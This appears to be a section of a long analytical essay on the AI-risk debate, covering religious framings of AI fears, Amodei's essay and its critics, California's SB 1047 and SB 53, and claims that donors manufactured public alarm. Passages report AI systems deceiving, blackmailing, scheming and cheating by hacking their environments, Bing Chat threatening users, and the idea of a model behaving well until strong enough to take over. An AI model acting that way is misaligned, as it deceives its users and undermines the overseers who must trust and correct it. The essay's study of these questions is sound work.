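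### Religious themes among AI's enthusiasts

Long before the pause letter, scholars of religion were writing about apocalyptic themes among AI enthusiasts. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both expressed alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they could live there in purified bodies. His leading examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would escape death by moving their minds into machines.

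Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream in technologists' promises today that technology will repair a broken world and prolong bodily life. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the effort to build an AI as intelligent as humans can be seen as millenarian, because its goal always seems to be in the future. That description applies to the companies building AI as well as the people who fear it.

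The anthropologist Beth Singler had earlier studied a hopeful group, a conference in Britain of transhumanists, who want to use technology to end suffering and death. She had also studied a fearful one, LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views. In 2010 a member proposed that a future superintelligence, built to do good, might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said that it had psychologically harmed some readers. Other members noticed how closely it resembled the hell they had heard about in Sunday school.

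That episode is close to the best evidence for Andreessen's comparison, though no proposal to slow AI depends on the idea. Singler heard religious language from the hopeful transhumanists too. She treats both kinds of prophecy as comments on human nature and present-day society, and doesn't judge whether they will come true.

Andreessen's essay in favor of AI also uses religious language. It opens by saying that he brings "the good news", which is what the word "gospel" means. It promises every child a tutor that offers "the machine version of infinite love", calls developing AI a moral obligation, and predicts a "material utopia" if machines take over all human work. Jacobs noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he praises it, but as mere code that wants nothing when he responds to people who fear it. In October 2023 Andreessen followed the essay with a manifesto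 made up largely of sentences that begin "We believe", like a creed. Fortune (2023) presented it alongside a statement by another investor, Masayoshi Son, who had told his shareholders that humanity and AI together would create a new kind of "superhuman". If religious language is a sign of error, that criticism applies as much to people who invest in AI as to people who fear it.

### Whether resemblance is evidence of error

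Climate change shows that a belief's resemblance to religion is a poor guide to whether it is true. Some activists talk about the end of the world and call on everyone to change how they live, but temperature measurements still show that the planet is warming. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares climate scientists with AI researchers and with evangelical Christians who predict that the world will soon end. It argues, more subtly than Andreessen, that religious stories people have absorbed without noticing may distort their estimates of risk, and it gives the philosopher Toby Ord as an example of someone who overrates the risk from AI compared with dangers such as climate change.

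A bias of this kind would distort judgments most where there is little to measure, so it is a greater worry for estimates of AI risk than for temperature records. But it could distort those estimates in either direction, since someone who grew up with the story that technology always turns out well may underrate a new danger.

Every past prophecy of the end of the world has failed. Those failures are strong evidence against predictions made with the same methods, such as searching scripture for dates. They are weaker evidence about human extinction in general than they seem, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true.

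The belief's resemblance to religion matters less than whether believers would keep it regardless of the evidence. Karpf's point that the AI safety community is close-knit gives a better reason for suspicion than parallels with the Book of Revelation, but a more reliable test is whether the belief leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

### Which claims can be tested

Some claims about AI risk do make such predictions. People who worried about AI had long expected that systems trained to earn high scores would find ways to cheat, and that some would deceive the people in charge of them. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists behaviour that developers have since seen in AI systems, including deception, blackmail, scheming and hacking the software environment to cheat. If years of testing had found nothing like this, sceptics would rightly have counted that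 in their favour.

These findings also count against Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. A system that schemes is pursuing a goal, whether or not it is alive. However, much of this behaviour appeared in tests, some of which researchers had designed to provoke it. The findings show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use or how much harm would follow.

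Forecasts about the speed of progress are testable too, if they are definite enough. Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and able to work alone for weeks, could be one or two years away. The word "could" makes that forecast hard to refute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more definite in his reply to the essay, giving roughly a 25% chance that such a system would exist within three years and a 50% chance within eight. One forecast of this kind proves little, but a series would show whether a forecaster's probabilities can be trusted.

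The claim that a sufficiently advanced AI would kill everyone is different, because nobody can test it safely. A year without disaster doesn't refute it, since that year's AI may not have been advanced enough. Some people add that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. That is possible, but Andreessen's complaint fully applies here. If someone treats bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as a disguise, no evidence can count against their belief. Researchers can partly address this by training a model to hide a goal and then checking whether their methods can find it, but they still have to guess whether those methods would work on a much more capable system.

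A claim that nobody can test as a whole may still be a reason to act. Nobody has run an experiment on a full nuclear war, and engineers judge a reactor's design without waiting for a meltdown. They test the parts and reason about how those parts could fail together. The case for AI risk should be judged the same way, by how many of its steps rest on observation and how many on argument alone. Much more of it rested on argument in June 2023 than does now.

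Andreessen's question about the danger zone remains the hardest of the three. AI companies have tried to answer it by specifying in advance which abilities would call for stricter precautions. Amodei admits that Anthropic has repeatedly set such thresholds that seemed important at first but later looked silly.

### Amodei and his critics on "doomerism"

The accusation of quasi-religious belief also comes from people who want more caution. Amodei thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence, but his first rule for discussing its risks is to "avoid doomerism". By this he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media accounts. They sounded like religion or science fiction, and they "called for extreme actions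 without having the evidence that would justify them". He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2026 politicians were neglecting a danger that had come considerably closer. In a footnote, he dismisses prophecies of salvation by AI for much the same reasons.

Amodei's argument against inevitable doom is technical. Pessimists reason that because gaining power helps with nearly all of the many tasks AI is trained on, the AI learns to seek power in general. Once it is capable enough, they argue, it takes power from humans. Amodei replies that this is a vague conceptual argument which people mistake for proof, and that it assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text, and he thinks later training mostly selects among these.

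He still makes a more modest claim, that models develop strange behaviour for many reasons and that some of it will be persistent and some destructive. In a very powerful system, that could cause a catastrophe. For example, a model might be trained on so many stories about machines that rebel that it comes to expect itself to rebel. This claim is more plausible than the pessimists' version because it doesn't depend on any one story, but that also makes it harder to refute.

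Amodei therefore asked for limited rules while researchers looked for evidence that might justify stronger ones. He added that researchers searching honestly must also be able to find evidence that there is no danger, which is roughly what Andreessen had demanded. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

Some people who are more worried than Amodei took offence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz called "doomerism" a slur, or at least an attack on people rather than their arguments. He said "quasi-religious" served to lower the standing of anyone much more concerned than Amodei. He argued that a plain account of what powerful AI might do is bound to sound like science fiction, and that Amodei was being somewhat hypocritical in complaining about this in an essay that begins with a scene from the film *Contact*.

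Mowshowitz also rejected Amodei's account of the history. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic interests, and named Andreessen, who had recently called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", as one of its bad-faith architects. Like Andreessen's, this is an argument from motive and needs evidence just as much. Mowshowitz conceded that his own side had made mistakes, including some model bills that would have applied to AI systems that were too small. He also now called the pause letter a mistake and said he had called it one at the time. In 2023 he had criticised the letter but supported it.

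Greenblatt agreed with Amodei that AI poses enormous risks, but put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%. He objected that Amodei had confused the view that the risk is very high with the sensationalists who hold it. Other sensationalists say the risk is low, and Amodei wouldn't want to be grouped with them. According to Greenblatt, some of Anthropic's own safety researchers think the risk is much higher than Amodei suggests. Amodei's argument that a takeover isn't inevitable doesn't refute them, since someone who puts the chance at 40% thinks humanity will probably avoid one.

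Greenblatt is right that a high estimate of the risk is not a religious attitude, and Amodei would have done better to name and quote the people he meant. Their disagreement about evidence is harder to settle. Greenblatt expects AI to take over AI research and quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, whose actions people couldn't understand even after long investigation. He thinks that what researchers learn from today's models may be only weakly relevant to such systems, and that Amodei relies on it too much. But if today's models are a poor guide to later ones, pessimists can't rely on them either, and an estimate like 40% has to rest largely on the kind of theoretical reasoning that Amodei distrusts.

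## California's SB 1047 and the demand for empirical evidence

In 2024 California's politicians had to decide how much evidence of danger they needed to justify a law on AI. In February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which aimed to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. Both chambers passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

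### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models". A model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. If another company fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, the result was also covered when that company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the cost thresholds would rise only with inflation.

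The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other equally grave harms to public safety also counted. The model had to cause the harm or materially help someone cause it. Repeating information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

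Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan. The developer had to explain in the plan how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, and then publish the plan with trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It couldn't release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

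The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. But these fines applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic asked for the change, which made it much weaker.

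SB 1047 could have delayed a model's release if tests revealed a danger that the company couldn't fix, and the planning and auditing it required would have taken some time. But it would not have paused AI development. It set no limit on how capable a model could be, and it didn't require companies to get permission to train or release one.

### "Science fiction fantasies"

Opponents said the bill would slow the industry. The Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group for technology companies that calls itself centre-left, said in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that legislators were passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". It said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world, and would hamstring California's leading industry. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an opinion piece in Reason,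 a magazine of the libertarian right, linked the bill to a billionaire-funded movement that wanted to pause AI research.

The bill's supporters included the Center for AI Safety, which receives money from Open Philanthropy. That foundation has ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, an opponent of the bill who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of such supporters with "EA just doing EA things".

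The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, suggested a better reason to view a modest bill as a way to slow AI development. If people who fear catastrophe win any law, they may come back for stronger ones until they have stopped the industry. Aaronson thought this was the only sensible explanation for many technology leaders' opposition, but pointed out that the same argument would rule out any regulation of AI.

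### What investors and researchers objected to

Many opponents did engage with the bill's text. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) wrote to Wiener that the $100 million threshold wouldn't protect start-ups, because many had raised more than that to pay for training. But a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on the computing for one model. The firm also warned that the computing used to train models was growing about fourfold every year, and counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. That was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, though, and the three models' figures were for training from scratch, where the threshold was more than three times higher.

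Andreessen Horowitz argued more persuasively that the bill would add little, since it is already a crime to make a bioweapon or launch a large cyberattack. Those laws punish the attacker, whereas SB 1047 addressed whether the company that made the attacker's tools had been careful. But Brookings noted that negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill largely spelled out what such care meant. If so, opponents overstated how much the bill would burden developers, though it may also have added less protection than its supporters hoped.

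Other objections described the bill inaccurately. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. An early draft did require companies to certify their safety statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, not making a wrong prediction. Legislators later removed the penalty.

These investors had a financial interest in the outcome, since Andreessen Horowitz managed investments in nearly a hundred AI developers. Martin Casado, one of its partners, acknowledged this after the veto, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Fortune, 2024). He added that someone in his position shouldn't drive the conversation, but that he had been doing so.

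Academic critics worried more about research. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also had a company, World Labs, that had raised $230 million, wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill would stifle open-source development, in which developers publish a model for anyone to download and modify, and hamper university research that depends on it. Li thought the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded. The requirement's wording was ambiguous when she wrote, but the final version covered only models that a developer still controlled.

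According to Brookings, people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless in itself. The bill could have discouraged companies from publishing their most capable models, though negligence law might have had the same effect.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argued in TIME that legislators should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. He urged Newsom to resist "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms". Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. The comparison works well for most uses of AI, but governments control some general-purpose products, such as fertiliser that can be made into explosives,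 when the worst use is bad enough. The final bill also required reasonable care rather than a guarantee.

In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley said that people who worried about rogue AI were mostly mistaking the ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence. He also said that such safeguards were overkill for a system that writes poetry. However, a model big enough for the bill to cover would rarely be limited to writing poetry.

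### Democrats against a Democrat's bill

The charge that the bill lacked evidence carried the most weight when it came from Wiener's own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to him on August 7 that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored demonstrable problems such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. She also objected that the bill relied on safety standards and tests that didn't exist yet.

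Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom a week later. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", as KQED reported. After legislators amended it, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again that it still lacked an evidentiary basis. They predicted that the bill would hardly hinder malicious people, who could download models published in other states, and proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons. The argument for such controls is strong for bioweapons, since a would-be attacker needs materials as well as instructions, but they don't help against cyberattacks, for which a computer is usually enough.

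Lofgren told Wiener that she was confident of his good intentions. Besides citing the lack of evidence, she warned in her letter that developers would stop releasing open-source models and that companies might leave California. She didn't accuse the bill's supporters of belonging to a cult, serving donors or seeking profit, which is one reason her letter is harder to dismiss than most attacks on the bill.

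Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, rejected her description. He complained that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" frightened by *The Terminator*, and said the bill did not focus on existential risks of that kind. He worried about new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks. He cited an expert who had tested a leading model for biological weapons risks and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. He also cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Wiener also listed nine other bills before the legislature on deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems.

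Lofgren and Wiener were partly addressing different claims. Lofgren said, correctly, that advanced models had not caused mass casualties. Wiener said that they were becoming more capable of helping someone cause them, which needs different evidence. His evidence was relevant but limited, consisting mostly of one tester's impression, one scientist's forecast and the companies' own warnings. A controlled comparison would have been more convincing, such as one that gave one group of people a model and another only a search engine, then checked which group got further.

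The word "existential" doesn't fit the bill's text, which never mentions extinction and sets a damage threshold of $500 million, an amount a bad hurricane can easily exceed. It fits some of the bill's supporters much better, such as the Center for AI Safety, which had declared a year earlier that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The bill also covers harm by a model acting with little human oversight, which sounds like a small-scale version of the loss of control they fear. As with the pause letter, people who feared extinction were backing a text that others could support for more ordinary reasons. Elon Musk also backed the bill, although he called it "a tough call".

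Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio were among the bill's best-known scientific supporters. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said the risks were probable and significant enough to make safety testing necessary. They added that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. This argument is only half right, because a company loses nothing by being liable for a disaster that never happens, but it still has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers.

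### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected to which models the bill covered. Regulating only the largest and most expensive ones, he wrote, could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

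He then said that California should not settle for any future law that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means measuring what successive models can do and projecting the trend. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month.

In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill had no basis in empirical evidence. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. This complaint has some merit, because the possibility that small models are dangerous is a reason to cover more models rather than to leave the large ones uncovered. But Newsom's doubt about using size as a measure of danger was reasonable,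 and many researchers shared it.

Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that any framework for AI risk should be based on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

### How much evidence should a law need?

Newsom and Lofgren both asked for evidence, but Newsom's condition was easier to meet. On a strict reading of her letter, Lofgren asked for proof that advanced models had already done serious harm, which would come too late in the case of a catastrophe. Researchers can study the trend in what models can do before anyone is hurt.

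*Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argued instead that governments should keep existing rules until they understood AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. For example, restricting a chatbot achieves little if a search engine already gives a terrorist the same instructions. As an example of a false alarm, Casado cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many people had called too dangerous to release. Companies had since released far more powerful models with little effect on security. He had also seen no meaningful example of deepfakes changing the 2024 presidential election.

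Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, and the bill partly accounted for it by excluding harm from information that was easy to find elsewhere. The false alarms are weaker evidence, because people's misjudgment of GPT-2 is little guide to the risks of models that can do much more.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the pause letter, argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. They concluded that governments shouldn't act on such guesses. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, including Li and Narayanan, took the more moderate position that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. This leaves room for modest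 or reversible ones.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to gather. Companies hold much of the information the public would need, and they choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

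Casper and colleagues also argued that industries use calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quoted S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They found that five of the 17 authors on Bommasani's article, including Li, had company ties that the article hadn't disclosed. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but not which ones.

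The article should have disclosed those ties, which give readers good reason to look at it more carefully. But they don't make its argument wrong, just as donors' money doesn't make warnings about AI wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks. By the mid-1960s, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the industry was denying their findings. In 2024 there was no comparable evidence that AI models would cause mass casualties, so a sceptic could ask for it in good faith.

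The paper's most useful idea is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing information.

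On that view, most of SB 1047 was justified even on the evidence available in 2024, because its safety plans, test records, audits and incident reports would have supplied some of the evidence Newsom was asking for. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was a substantive rule and needed a stronger case. But process rules have drawbacks too. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk to avoid being sued, which would make the reports less informative.

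A calculation with invented numbers shows why the standard of evidence should depend on the proposed law. Suppose it will take three years to find out whether a danger is real. Over those years, a law costs $1 billion a year, or $3 billion in total, and prevents $60 billion of damage if the danger is real. Passing it now is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 5%, because 5% of $60 billion is $3 billion. If the law costs $10 billion a year, perhaps because it keeps useful products off the market, the chance has to be above 50%. If the $1 billion law also forces companies to reveal enough to settle the question in one year, and legislators can then repeal it if the danger is imaginary, a chance of just under 2% is enough.

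The example favors early action, because it assumes that the law works perfectly and that legislators repeal laws they don't need, which they often fail to do. It also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, since somebody still has to judge whether the chance is nearer 1% or 10%. But refusing to estimate the chance doesn't avoid the choice, because waiting is only sensible if the chance is low enough.

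### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts to do the analysis he wanted. Fortune (2024) noted that Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, would lead the effort. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess their models, and that the state collect incident reports.

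Wiener had meanwhile introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. A California State Senate press release said the bill would turn safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. SB 53 is therefore milder than SB 1047, contrary to the fear that one safety law would lead to harsher ones. It consists mostly of the process rules that Casper and colleagues had recommended for governments that know too little.

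## The claim that wealthy donors manufactured fear of AI

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors and the groups they fund. Roytburg (2025) reported the argument for Fortune in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks had earlier complained about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", and an exasperated Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*.

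Sacks argues that a few rich people with ties to effective altruism have given more than $1 billion to work on existential risk from AI. They include Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. He says their money supports hundreds of groups with a shared vocabulary, which makes a small circle look like a broad consensus and spreads alarm to the public. As evidence that this worked, he cites polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm, a difference he attributes to "propaganda money".

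The argument can hold even if nobody is lying, because donors can decide how many people earn a living by developing an idea. A reporter looking for an expert will then find many who support that idea. Some critics of the AI industry agree with Sacks about the role of funding. Sayash Kapoor, who had attacked the pause letter, said that interest in extinction risk had been "very strategically funded".

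There is good evidence that donors built much of the field of AI safety, but the evidence mostly goes against Sacks's claim that the field then turned Americans against AI.

### How the total reaches $1 billion

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic. In December 2023 she published a guide to what she calls the "AI existential risk" ecosystem. She explained the $1 billion figure in a post on X, a copy of which is in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks. Two summaries of publicly available data had given totals of $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Weiss-Blatt added this to both totals and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

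The total passes $1 billion only because of one gift. Buterin made it in 2021 in a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu, according to *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a primer from the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank. The gift accounts for 57% of the smaller total and 43% of the larger one. The institute that received it does lobby in Washington, but an organisation can take decades to spend a gift of that size, so the total shows what donors have made available rather than what anyone has spent on persuasion. Bankman-Fried's share also came before most Americans had any opinion about chatbots, since his giving had stopped by the time FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

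The number of groups is harder to establish. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors wrote in 2024 that effective altruism had created a network of hundreds of organisations, but the appendix they cited lists organisations from the whole movement, which also pays for malaria nets. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted specifically to existential risk from AI. Her own map does have hundreds of entries, but it counts a blog and a lobbying group as one entry each, and Roytburg notes that the entries range from university labs to nonprofits and blogs.

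Anyone who draws such a map has to make awkward choices. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* records one researcher's attempt, over several weeks in the spring of 2026, to chart the whole field. The discussion of the results turned to Ought, a nonprofit that became Elicit, a company whose software helps scientists with their research. Ought's donors may have had AI risk in mind, but a biologist who uses Elicit to find papers isn't hearing warnings about an AI catastrophe.

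The split between research and advocacy also matters, and the headline total doesn't show it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation and by far the largest donor, put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline" of talent that included research grants and scholarships as well as think tanks and YouTube channels. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the foundation's AI safety grants at $336 million since 2014 and about $50 million in 2024, with 68% of the 2024 money going to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The wiki is an unofficial compilation, so these numbers are rough. If they are close, most of the foundation's AI safety spending in 2024 went to technical work.

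*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts only technical organisations and finds that their number has grown by 24% a year, doubling about every three years. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is among the largest categories. This research also feeds the alarm, because a test in which a model deceives its users makes a good headline. But such a test can also find no deception, and other people can repeat it, so it is poorly suited to propaganda.

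### Fellows in Washington and reporters in newsrooms

The story about donors reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans for licensing AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. The programme's organiser, the Horizon Institute, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit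 placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The critics whom Politico quoted in 2023 thought the fellows would draw Congress towards remote dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology firms immediately, which would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with ties to the foundation. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also interpreted the report as suggesting that the fellows might sympathise with the big AI labs. These critics accused the donors of shielding AI companies from regulation, whereas two years later Sacks accused them of stirring up hostility to the industry. The same grants could have had either effect, or neither, and a list of who paid whom can't show which.

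Placements alone don't show influence. An office that accepts an AI fellow is probably interested in AI already, so a later bill on the subject from that senator proves little. A fellow who persuaded a senator to reverse a position would be much stronger evidence. Even without such evidence, part of the complaint is valid, because voters should know when a donor with a stake in the issue pays a congressional aide's salary, whatever the donor believes.

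Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also drew on later Politico articles, published in 2024, about lobbying by groups with billionaire donors and about the Future of Life Institute's windfall. In Germany, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal Free Democrats, made the same argument, writing that discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically". It cited California's SB 1047 as perhaps the best example of the donors' influence.

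The accusation also extends to journalism, which is more relevant to Sacks's claim because news reaches far more Americans than congressional fellows do. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the centre's funders. The Dossier's more partisan *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls the arrangement a "fear factory" and calculates that the centre's grants to working journalists average more than $7,600 an article. That is about six weeks' pay for a typical American reporter, which is generous for a news item but ordinary for an investigation. To find out whether the money slants coverage, someone would have to compare the funded reporters' articles with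 those of their colleagues on the same beat.

Weiss-Blatt, the researcher Sacks cites, treats donors as only one of several causes of the fear of AI. She also offers a simpler explanation for the frightening headlines, which is that people read them. A Guardian editor said that the paper's articles on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as those on best cases, which gives editors a reason to run such stories without any influence from donors. One analysis of British headlines in early 2023 found that just 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses. The 2024 primer also blames AI companies for advertising their products as terrifyingly powerful.

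### Whether the donors had a plan

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, told Fortune that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that AI could do a great deal more good but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The foundation said it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. The statement answers the charge that the foundation hates technology, but it doesn't address how much influence a single donor should have over a field.

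Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more directly, telling Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt make out, and that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious is no argument against it. Weiss-Blatt answers that the whole network is "top down" rather than grassroots. Both descriptions can be accurate, because hundreds of groups may depend on the same few donors and still pursue different ends, as university departments do when they apply to the same research council. Showing coordination would require evidence beyond shared funding, such as instructions from a funder about what to say, or grants that stopped when a group said something else.

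The evidence on the donors' preferences suggests they avoided the general public for years. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has written that many effective altruist institutions didn't want to pay for public advocacy for one because they could lose influence. Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, argued for quiet work in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes rather than to "splashy public communications". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* complains that AI safety traditionally excluded the public by design. Transformer is a Tarbell publication, so it isn't neutral, but it is criticising its own side.

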